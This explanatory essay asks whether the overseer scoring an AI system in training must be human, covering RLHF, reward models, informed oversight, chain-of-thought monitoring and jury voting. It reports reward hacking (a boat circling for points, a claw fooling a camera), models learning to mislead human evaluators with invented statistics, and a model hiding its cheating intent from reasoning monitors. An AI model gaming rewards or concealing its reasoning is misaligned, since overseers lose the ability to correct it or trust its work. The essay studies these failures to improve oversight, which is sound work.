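# Must the Overseer of an AI System in Training Be a Human?

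## What is an overseer, and who or what does the job today?

In the training of an AI system, an overseer is whatever judges how good the system's behaviour is. Training needs these judgements because developers do not write out the behaviour they want line by line. They start with a large neural network that has already learned from a great deal of text, have it attempt tasks, and adjust it so that behaviour the overseer scored highly becomes more likely. Most accounts picture the overseer as one person reading the answers of the system being trained, called the trainee, but a panel of people, a person with software tools, another AI system, or an automatic check such as a software test can also do the job. Because mistaken scores shape the trainee too, researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep such systems from doing harm, disagree about which of these to trust as overseer and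 whether some part of the role must stay with humans.

### The training loop

Suppose developers want a system that writes summaries of medical research and defends them under questioning. They give it a question q, such as whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure. The trainee assigns a probability π(a | q) to every possible answer a and draws one. Here, an answer consists of a two-page summary followed by replies to a sceptical reader. The overseer evaluates the whole answer and returns a numerical score, R(q, a). Training then changes the network's parameters to raise the average of R.

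One widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization, makes the step easy to follow. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe it, the trainee produces several answers to the same question, the overseer scores each one, and the recipe converts each score r into an "advantage":

advantage = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

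If four drafts of the summary score 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the last draft more probable and the first less probable. The middle two contribute nothing to the update.

So only the differences between scores matter. The trainee learns nothing from a round in which the overseer gives all four drafts a 5. If the overseer gives the 7 to the most authoritative-sounding draft, and that draft misreports a trial, the trainee learns to misreport trials in an authoritative tone. Practical versions of the recipe slow the damage by limiting the size of each step and penalising drift from the starting model, but nothing in the loop other than the overseer checks the summary against the trial.

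### Reward models and reward hacking

When people make the judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) called direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. It proposed that people instead compare a modest sample of outputs, two at a time. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the trainee then trains on those predictions.

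Comparisons have the advantage that people often find them easier to give than marks out of ten. A common way to turn them back into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each output a score r such that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one output to the other:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means about 95% do. Once the reward model has fitted such scores to a few thousand comparisons of research summaries, it can score any number of further summaries without a person reading them. So even in plain RLHF, where everyone would say the overseer is human, the reward model produces most of the scores by extrapolating from a sample of human judgments.

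Both the extrapolation and the people can go wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, so it can do very well by shutting its eyes. In the paper's subtler example, a designer might reward a robot for using bleach, because a robot that uses more bleach in an ordinary office has probably done more cleaning. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked the goal well enough stops tracking it once something optimises hard for the measure.

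Real AI systems can earn high rewards without doing the task their designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including one about an agent that researchers trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the course. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

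Anyone watching that boat could tell that it was not racing, but people who judge success directly can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues discuss this kind of oversight and describe a 2017 experiment in which human evaluators judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The evaluators watched on a screen from a single camera angle, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Movements that happened to look like grasping earned approval, and training made them more common, so the robot could learn this without any model of the evaluators. The team fixed the fault by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

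I take the claw to be the more instructive of the two cases for the question of who should oversee.

A system with a human overseer can still hack its reward, but it exploits different weaknesses, which in that experiment were a single viewpoint and a poor sense of depth. With the research summary, the weakness is the reader's limited time. A reader who has ten minutes and doesn't intend to open the cited papers will reward a summary that looks well sourced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the same weakness in deployed language models. Models that learn from human ratings sometimes flatter the user, and sometimes give answers that even a specialist would need real effort to check.

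### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Researchers call the general difficulty "scalable oversight", a term with two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of getting a system to behave safely despite "limited access to the true objective function". In their example of a robot that cleans an office, the true measure of success is how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the office in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills" that the task calls for.

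The 2016 problem is that a good judge exists but is too expensive to consult often, while the 2022 problem is that there may be no unaided person who could judge well, however long they took. A pharmacologist who needs two days to check one summary against its sources is an example of the first problem. If the trainee combines evidence from fields that no single pharmacologist commands, extra days will not help. A cheap and fast AI rater (an AI system that scores another system's outputs) could ease the first problem without solving the second.

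Neither definition specifies what the overseer is. The 2016 definition mentions an objective and limited access to it but not a person, although the limited signal in the office example comes from a human user. The 2022 definition uses "us" for those who are outperformed, but does not specify who or what supervises. Later papers differ on this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, restate the 2016 definition as a problem of using limited human oversight well, whereas *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a weak human or model supervising a stronger system.

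### Hugh's three jobs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a thought experiment in which a person called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Arthur can usually rely on these estimates without asking Hugh.

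The procedure does not depend on Hugh being human. It needs only a map from behaviour to judgement, which is all that R was in the training loop. A committee or an AI rater could replace Hugh without changing any of the steps. Christiano hoped for replacements of this kind, with developers starting from a simple overseer and a simple agent and strengthening the two together. But a coin toss also maps behaviour to judgements, and nobody should train on one, so meeting this formal requirement is not enough. A candidate for Hugh's place must also be shown to give judgements that are safe to train on.

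Hugh seems so naturally to be a person partly because he does three jobs at once. He has views about what good behaviour is, he rates Arthur's options, and he can approve or reject changes to Arthur's design, including a change of overseer. In the case of the research summary the jobs look like this:

- Setting the standard is deciding what counts as good, for example that a summary must report how strong the evidence is and must not leave out trials that point the other way.
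- Delivering the judgement is taking in a particular draft and returning a 7.
- Holding final authority is having the power to correct or replace the overseer and the standard. Whoever holds it can respond to the discovery that the scores favour sheer length by retraining the reward model, rewriting the instructions or stopping the run.

Developers already split these jobs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a method in which people write a list of principles in ordinary language, and language models use the list to generate training data, including preferences between answers. People set the standard and an AI system makes the judgements, while the developers can still rewrite the list. In ordinary RLHF, the same person can both set the standard and judge. A rater who has no written instructions and just clicks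 on the better of two summaries helps set the standard with every click. That rater seldom has final authority, which rests with the company.

Whether a human has to do the job may therefore have three different answers. Delivering judgements is a high-volume task, and where someone can check a verdict afterwards, whether to replace the human depends largely on reliability and cost. Setting the standard is difficult in a different way. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user whose family disagrees about euthanasia for a comatose uncle asks a model how to weigh in. People differ on what the right response would be, and a more accurate rater does not settle whose view should count. Final authority is rarely used, and the issue there is who can intervene and who answers for the result. Evidence that a machine reads trial reports more accurately than a doctor is relevant to who should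 deliver judgements, but it is no reason to let the machine decide what summaries are for or to take away the doctor's power to switch it off.

### Who or what does the job in 2026

Yang and colleagues sort published training methods into five levels, according to how much people still have to supply while learning goes on.

- L0, per-instance human supervision. People provide the target for each training example. The comparisons behind a reward model belong here, and so does the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems with reference answers. A program does the marking, but each new problem needs an answer of its own.
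- L1, human-grounded evaluation. People's criteria go into an evaluator that can score many outputs. DeepSeekMath V2 uses a language model to assess written proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour.
- L2, reward beyond human evaluation. The score comes from some other source, such as the result of running a program or agreement among the trainee's own answers. A method called TTRL samples many answers to one question, treats the most common as correct, and rewards every attempt that matches it. If the majority is wrong, training reinforces the error.
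- L3, experience beyond human design. Machines now produce the exercises as well. Agent World Model builds working software environments from compact descriptions, complete with databases, tools, tasks and criteria for success, while people set broad goals and limits.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution. Tasks, scores and trainee all change together in a lasting loop. Yang and colleagues present this level as an ideal. Existing systems reach parts of it: in CURE, a model generates both programs and the tests for them, so that better programs expose weak tests and better tests give the programs more informative feedback, though the software that runs them stays fixed.

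A single system can occupy several levels. Standard RLHF spans L0 and L1, because people make the comparisons and the reward model reuses them. The research summary would probably sit there too, since it has no answer key and no program can run it to see whether it works. The change that matters most for the overseer question is complete by L2, where the score no longer depends mainly on human judgement. L3 and L4 also change who sets the exercises. Even at L4, Yang and colleagues leave intent, safety constraints and independent oversight to people. As the level rises, people mainly deliver fewer of the judgements, and Yang and colleagues warn that a higher level does not indicate greater reliability or better alignment.

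A list of published methods doesn't show what the leading companies use, and there is little public information about this. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that developers rely mainly on human feedback to make general-purpose models helpful and harmless. They also found that methods that give human evaluators AI assistance on complex tasks have limited reliability, and wrote that the extent of their use on the most advanced models "is not publicly known". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists both human and AI feedback as common ingredients of current training, but notes that human labels are expensive and often collected in advance, while machine labels can be brittle. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production.

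These statements are compatible, provided that "scalable oversight protocols" is read narrowly. AI raters that apply human criteria are common, but there is no documented use of more elaborate schemes for judging a trainee that may outperform its judge. One such scheme is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a weaker judge. Whether Constitutional AI counts as scalable oversight depends on the definition. It lets a small amount of human input guide a large amount of training, which solves the 2016 problem, but it is doubtful whether it solves the 2022 one, because nothing in the method guarantees that the rater can keep up with the trainee. The lack of documentation does not prove that developers don't use the more elaborate schemes, since Bengio and colleagues report that developers share information about their safeguards unevenly. The record supports only the conclusion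 that both people and AI systems judge frontier models during training, in proportions that outsiders cannot determine.

People formally keep final authority, but Bodkin and colleagues give reasons to worry about how much control they have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet that description without understanding the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. Some of this evidence is individual testimony, and all of it concerns research work in general rather than the scoring of trainees. But this research includes changes to training recipes,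 and a developer who has approved a reward model without understanding it would find it hard to notice when its scores go wrong.

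## What must an overseer be like for its judgements to be safe to train on?

The requirements for an overseer depend on how training uses its scores, and they are stricter than those for marking essays. An examiner who misjudges one essay in 1,000 does little harm in a school. The same error rate does more harm in training, because the AI system produces far more answers and learns from the overseer's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

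### Why a smarter overseer is not enough

In 2016 Christiano described the reward engineering problem, a name he borrowed from the researcher Daniel Dewey. In this problem, developers are training an agent A with help from another agent H, which is smarter than A and makes good decisions. They can consult H as often as they like and use any other tools they have. They need to turn H's help into a reward that A maximizes by making good decisions too.

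This set-up is generous because it ignores both the resources needed to consult a good judge and the worry that the trainee may outperform its judge. Even so, H may not be able to score A's work correctly just by looking at it. In Christiano's counterexample, someone asks A for an original drawing, and A copies an existing one with a few changes. A had to look at only one picture, but H might have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure that it is not a copy. H can still give the copy full marks, even if H is a better artist and critic than A.

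The research summary has the same problem. A trainee can leave out an awkward trial after coming across only that one, but a pharmacologist who wants to be certain that nothing is missing has to search the literature. A knows more than H about its own action, because the computation that produced the action is evidence about it, and H may never see that evidence.

Having A learn from H's behaviour instead of H's scores doesn't help much. In one form of imitation learning, a second network is trained to distinguish A's drawings from H's, and A is trained to fool it. That network then has to spot the copy, and it is no better placed to do so than H was. Another approach infers H's goals from H's behaviour and uses them to score A. Anything that scores A is an overseer, though, and this one lacks the same information H did.

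### Informed oversight

The requirement that this example violates is informed oversight: the overseer must know whatever the trainee knows that bears on whether an action is good. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives a more formal version. Write U(y) for the true value of an action y and B(y) for the overseer's score. Then B(y) has to be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the trainee. One way to spell that out is

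E[ U(y) − B(y) | everything the trainee knows ] = 0, for every action y open to the trainee

If the trainee cannot use what it knows to predict whether the overseer will score an action too high or too low, then the action it expects to score best is also the one it expects to be best, and chasing the score is harmless.

The condition allows the overseer to be wrong, even often, as long as the trainee cannot predict the direction of the mistakes. Whether an overseer meets the condition also depends on the trainee. An overseer that is adequate for a clumsy system can become inadequate for the same system after some months of training, even if its own judgement is as good as before.

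Arbital illustrates the difficulty with puzzles in which making something is easier than checking it. In one, the trainee has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the entries belong to some full solution. The trainee solves the whole grid but submits only part of it. A cleverer overseer can also find solutions, but most of them won't match the part it received, so it cannot tell whether that part is valid. In another, the trainee has to draw a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. An overseer that cannot detect hidden messages has to give every cat picture the same score, whether or not it contains one.

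A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the Sudoku trainee can prove its case by showing the full grid, so the overseer can demand the grid. Nobody can give a short proof that a picture hides no message, although producing a hidden message proves that it does. Plagiarism is like the cat pictures, since showing the source proves copying but nothing brief proves originality. A research summary contains both sorts of claim. A reader can check "this trial found a fall of 8 points" on the cited page, but "no other trial disagrees" comes with no such page. Overseers should expect most trouble with claims that have no short proof, where they need someone with a reason to look for evidence against the claim.

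The formal condition is also incomplete, because it concerns only what the trainee knows. The robot claw that hid its failure from the camera knew nothing about its evaluators. Imagine a company that trains a system to protect its network and rewards it whenever an alarm stays silent. One of the many things the system tries happens to disable the alarm. Training reinforces this, though neither the system nor the company understands why it worked. So an overseer has to withstand whatever the trainee could find by trial and error, as well as whatever it could work out.

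### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Suppose the true verdict r on an answer is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad, and the overseer reports the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer is like. A good answer then scores 1 with probability 1 − e, and a bad one scores 1 with probability e. One line covers both cases:

expected score = (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

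For any e below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so good answers still score higher on average. At e = 1/2 the factor is zero, and the overseer's verdicts are no better than coin tosses. With e = 0.3, good answers average 0.7 and bad ones 0.3. Individual verdicts are often wrong, so the trainee needs more of them to learn the same lesson, but the mistakes cancel out over many rounds.

Now take an overseer that goes wrong on only one output in 1,000, but always in the same direction, because that output has some feature that earns a top score which nothing else reaches. A developer who draws a single answer will almost never meet the problem. A developer who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score gets a fooling output whenever the batch contains at least one, and the probability of that is

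1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 100 draws it is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is above 99%. The overseer is the same in every case, but the developer selects harder on its scores when there are more draws.

The overseer with random errors is wrong 300 times as often as the other, but it is still much safer to train on. If half of all answers are good, then 70% of the answers it passes are good. If it judges each answer twice and passes only those that succeed both times, 84% are good. Judging a fooling output twice doesn't help the other overseer, because it gives the output the same top score both times.

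Training can have the same effect without anyone drawing 1,000 answers at once. The strength of the penalty on drift from the starting model is usually written β. A trainee does best under this penalty by multiplying the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score and e is now the constant 2.718, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the fooling outputs begin at one in 1,000 and score 4 points more than everything else. With β = 2, the multiplier is about 7 and the fooling outputs stay below 1% of all answers. With β = 0.5, it is nearly 3,000 and they make up three quarters. A strong penalty therefore protects against a bad overseer, but it also holds back, by the same factor, an honest answer that deserves its extra 4 points.

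In practice, errors lie between these extremes, because an overseer goes wrong more often on some kinds of answer than on others. A reader might pass 90% of careful summaries, 20% of careless ones, and every summary that contains an invented table of statistics. If such tables are rare at the start, the reader's overall accuracy looks good, yet summaries with invented tables receive a higher average reward than careful ones. Accuracy measured on a sample of ordinary answers would not reveal this, so it is hard to establish how reliable an overseer is under training.

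### The list of requirements

The plagiarism example and the calculations account for part of what an overseer needs. For the rest it helps to take a single judgement apart, as Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do. In their model a person values a piece of behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it:

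true value = Σ (how far the feature is present) × (how much it matters)

score given = Σ (how far the evaluator believes it is present) × (how much it matters)

Suppose accuracy in a summary has a weight of 4 and readability a weight of 1. A readable summary that is half accurate has a true value of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, but a reader who believes it is fully accurate gives it 5. The extra 2 points come entirely from the reader's false belief about the summary, not from a flaw in the reader's values. The reader might believe this because they didn't see enough to judge the summary's accuracy, or because they saw everything and still couldn't judge it. Lang and Forré add that people may also be unable to state how much each feature matters to them.

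Putting these together with the demands of the training loop gives seven requirements.

1. Competence. With everything relevant on the table, the overseer must be able to tell good from bad. Lang and Forré give the case of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where a reader may see every line and still not know whether it is correct. Such a reader's scores have to track something else, perhaps tidiness, and the trainee then learns to be tidy.
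2. Information. The overseer must have whatever the trainee has that bears on the action, for the reason that the copied drawing illustrates.
3. A sound standard. An overseer that measures length perfectly, under the instruction that longer is better, will train a system to pad. Greater accuracy makes this worse.
4. Resistance to manipulation. The trainee writes the very text that the overseer has to judge, so it has some control over the overseer's evidence. Flattery works on some people, and other tricks may work on machines. A capable agent might also tamper with the program that records the reward, in which case the quality of the overseer's judgement no longer matters.
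5. Errors that the trainee cannot exploit. Random mistakes slow training down and systematic ones steer it. When the overseer is itself an AI system, it may share blind spots with the trainee.
6. Enough speed at low enough cost. If a pharmacologist needs two days to check a summary properly, scoring 100,000 summaries takes 200,000 working days, or about 800 working years. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the trainee can score fewer than one in ten of its outputs before oversight costs more than the thing it oversees, and some cheaper method has to fill in the rest.
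7. Openness to correction. Nobody can establish the other six in advance, so whoever holds final authority must be able to find a fault in the overseer and fix it before the trainee has learned much from it. That takes a reliable record of what happened. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend write-once storage for transcripts of its agents' activity, according to The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

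These requirements conflict. Gathering more information takes time and money. A reward model saves both, but its extrapolation causes many systematic errors.

Lang and Forré's proposal would relax the fifth requirement. If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could treat the score as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred, not the actual behaviour. Someone who approved of the robot claw because it seemed to hold the object has correctly indicated that holding the object is good. An overseer who makes predictable mistakes would then be usable, so long as the developers could predict them as well as the trainee can. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré accept that no one can model a person's beliefs exactly, since no one has a list of the features that the person is thinking in. They suggest using large AI models to build an approximate belief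 model that is broad enough to cover the real one. That would mean relying on another AI system, whose mistakes would also need checking.

### Showing the overseer the trainee's reasoning

When the trainee knows things the overseer doesn't, a natural remedy is to let the overseer see how the trainee arrived at its action. This is easy if, for example, a drawing program looked at a particular painting while it worked, since developers can show the overseer which painting. It is much harder if the program learned the painting during training and reproduces it from its parameters without looking anything up.

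Christiano therefore considered training the agent to explain itself, with a reward that adds a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's evaluation. These two parts conflict when a good explanation lowers the evaluation of the action, a case Saunders examines in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Suppose the note "this follows an existing picture" adds a bonus of 2 points for being informative but lowers the evaluation by 4. The agent then scores higher by leaving it out. Raising the bonus to 5 would get the note written, but an agent that chooses its actions as well as its explanations can then get the bonus by favouring actions with a lot to explain.

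Many current models already write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, resemble an explanation and can reveal what the answer leaves out. Suppose the trainee writes "the sponsor stopped this trial early, but the summary reads better without that" and then omits the fact. An overseer that sees only the summary gives it a 7, while one that also reads the steps makes the better judgement and gives it a 2.

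Training on that 2 can teach the trainee to hide an omission instead of avoiding it. The other attempts may include an honest summary that scores 5 and a summary that scores 7 because it omits the same fact but nothing in its steps reveals the omission. The update then favours the silent omission over the honest summary. The score covers the steps and the summary together, so the trainee can improve it by changing either, and changing the steps is easier. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this pattern in 2025, when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

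This is why developers now read the chain of thought but try not to grade it. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. Keeping to that has been difficult. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally read the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with its analysis. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that if later models learn to reason from examples supplied by such models, they could partly inherit the habit of concealment.

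The usual compromise splits the overseer in two. A grader sees the behaviour and sets the score, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and raises an alarm without affecting the reward. This deliberately weakens informed oversight, because the grader has less information than the developers could have given it. The separation is also never complete. If developers scrap every training run that the monitor flags and keep the rest, they are selecting for runs that the monitor doesn't flag. The argument about picking the best of 1,000 applies here too, although the effect is slower.

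The compromise also depends on the overseer having reasoning to read. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that, according to AI safety researchers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests, during training and before deployment, of how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers can use such tests to find out that the overseer is losing this information, but the tests don't provide a substitute for it.

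### How an unaided person measures up

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a human overseer against this list in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model better at its task or better at seeming so, and chose two tasks with reliable answers to compare against.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. The team trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. In the programming task, the model had to write a short Python program. It was rewarded if the program passed the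 two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from the model before or after this training. The team hired 35 readers, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts.

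| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

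Approval rose in all three set-ups after the training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, readers ended up wrong more than half the time. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on outputs produced after the training, so a few gullible people do not account for the result. Laziness does not explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs produced after it and wrote slightly more tests.

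The model's methods closely match the idea of systematic error. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers tended to contradict themselves or cite irrelevant evidence, and people noticed. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. For one wrong answer about open-access journals, the model made up economic figures, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so people stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on tests. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed most of the full set.

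Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness instead of one that imitated human judgement. Those models did get better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The trouble therefore came from the reward rather than the training method.

Later work has cast doubt on how much of this would happen in a well-run training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the reading experiment's code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore judge only whether an argument sounded right. The code also showed the trainee only the first 482 tokens of the passage, which the critics estimated was too little to settle the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. In their rerun, the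 trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer base model that could hold it, and had the trainee reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they hid the story again and kept the other changes, the trainee no longer got worse as its reward rose, but it did little better than guessing. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found milder faults, such as task descriptions cut short in about a third of cases, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

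Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators with little time, who also cannot check a long article against every argument. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, although they acknowledged that the leading laboratories probably have the resources to avoid it.

The critics have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. A competent developer would not withhold the passage from the reward model, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to ordinary training. But the dispute helps show what an overseer needs, because the critics' rerun is close to a controlled test of the information requirement. Training produced little more than guesses when the passage was hidden from both overseer and trainee, and correct answers when it was restored. The outcome did not depend on whether the overseer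 was a person in either case.

The critique also doesn't change the evaluators' verdicts. However the model came to argue as it did, attentive people who had the passage in front of them and money at stake approved about two thirds of its wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. After training of this type, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect rating, and in a marketplace setting the model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). That study counted types of language, not wrong verdicts, so it supports Wen and colleagues' account of the methods more than their numbers.

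All of this evidence comes from people working under time limits. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability and collected only verdicts of right or wrong, so their results don't show how a specialist with several hours would have done. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading task, which suggests that the specialist would have done well. But the sixth requirement rules out spending hours on each judgement at the scale of training. Someone who spends three minutes on a judgement can be consulted often but lacks the information. Allowing two days might solve that, but the person could then score only a small fraction of what the trainee produces.

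A person may be best placed to meet the third requirement, since the standard is supposed to express what people want. But an evaluator with the right values can still have false beliefs about the text. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study presumably wanted correct answers, and they earned more for spotting them, but they approved wrong ones because the arguments looked sound. Many of them made the same mistake, and shared errors do not cancel out as random errors do. Being human is therefore not enough to make an overseer safe.

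## Can a group of people judge better than one person?

The readers who approved so many wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment worked alone, whereas groups of three to five people had produced the correct answers. A group therefore seems like the obvious replacement for a lone overseer. Its members could all judge the same answer and vote, or each could judge only what falls within their own field. They could also split a judgement too big for any one person into manageable pieces.

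### Voting

The mathematical case for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people each say whether an answer is right or wrong. Each person is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. Then

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up over every k above n/2

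Here k is the number of people who judge correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above 1/2, the majority's chance of being correct rises toward 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.75, it is 84% for three people, 90% for five and 97% for eleven. If p is below 1/2, the chance falls as the group grows. With p = 0.4, it is 32% for five people and about 2% for 101.

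The theorem requires only that people do somewhat better than a coin toss and err independently; they needn't be experts. The independence condition is doubtful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, collected data that allow a rough test of it. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's model Gemini had given to users, and asked people to research each sentence online and decide whether it was accurate. The 475 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and had been screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The researchers compared the participants' verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters.

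Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. The majority vote, over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was correct 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been correct about 90% of the time, and even three would have reached 84%.

Some of the shortfall may come from how the ratings were counted. Sentences had 5.5 ratings on average, so some had fewer, and a tie counted as "Inaccurate", which is wrong when the sentence was accurate. Differences in skill between raters should matter little, because a rater drawn at random from a mixed pool is correct with the pool's average probability. A more likely explanation is that some sentences are harder than others, and people tend to misjudge the same ones.

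Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of sentences are easy and each rater gets them right 90% of the time. The other 30% contain a trap, such as a widely copied error that comes up first in everyone's search, and each rater gets those right only 40% of the time. A single rater is then correct on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of sentences. Five raters who vote get 99% of the easy sentences right but only 32% of the traps, which makes 79% overall, close to what Jain and colleagues observed. Seven raters would do slightly worse than five. A very large panel would get almost every easy sentence right and almost every trap wrong, for a total of about 70%, which is below the single rater's 75%.

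A group's judgment suffers less when its members find the same sentences hard than when they make the same mistakes. If people were only guessing on the hard sentences, each with a 50% chance of being right, adding raters would neither help nor hurt on those sentences. The accuracy figures don't show whether raters were guessing or making the same mistakes, but they do suggest that difficulty is concentrated in certain sentences. People's accuracy fell to 71.3% on 280 sentences about which an AI rater was unsure.

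Averaging scores instead of counting votes runs into a similar limit. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of n raters is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent raters, and 1,000 raters are worth 3.3. No budget buys a fourth.

The extra ratings also took time. Participants completed about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, so a vote of 5.5 people used about 13 minutes of labour per sentence. That was 5.5 times the labour of a single rating, and it raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

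For training, the type of error voting removes matters more than the overall gain in accuracy. Voting removes random mistakes, which training can tolerate, but makes systematic ones more common. In the invented example, a trap fools a single rater 60% of the time, a panel of five 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A trainee that learns to write such sentences would therefore get rewarded more reliably by the panel than by one person. Voting is still useful where a single careless verdict could do harm, but it is a poor defence against a trainee that has found a trick that fools most people.

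A panel would do better if its members made different mistakes, which is a reason to choose people with different training. (Where they disagree because they want different things, there may be no correct verdict for the majority to find.)

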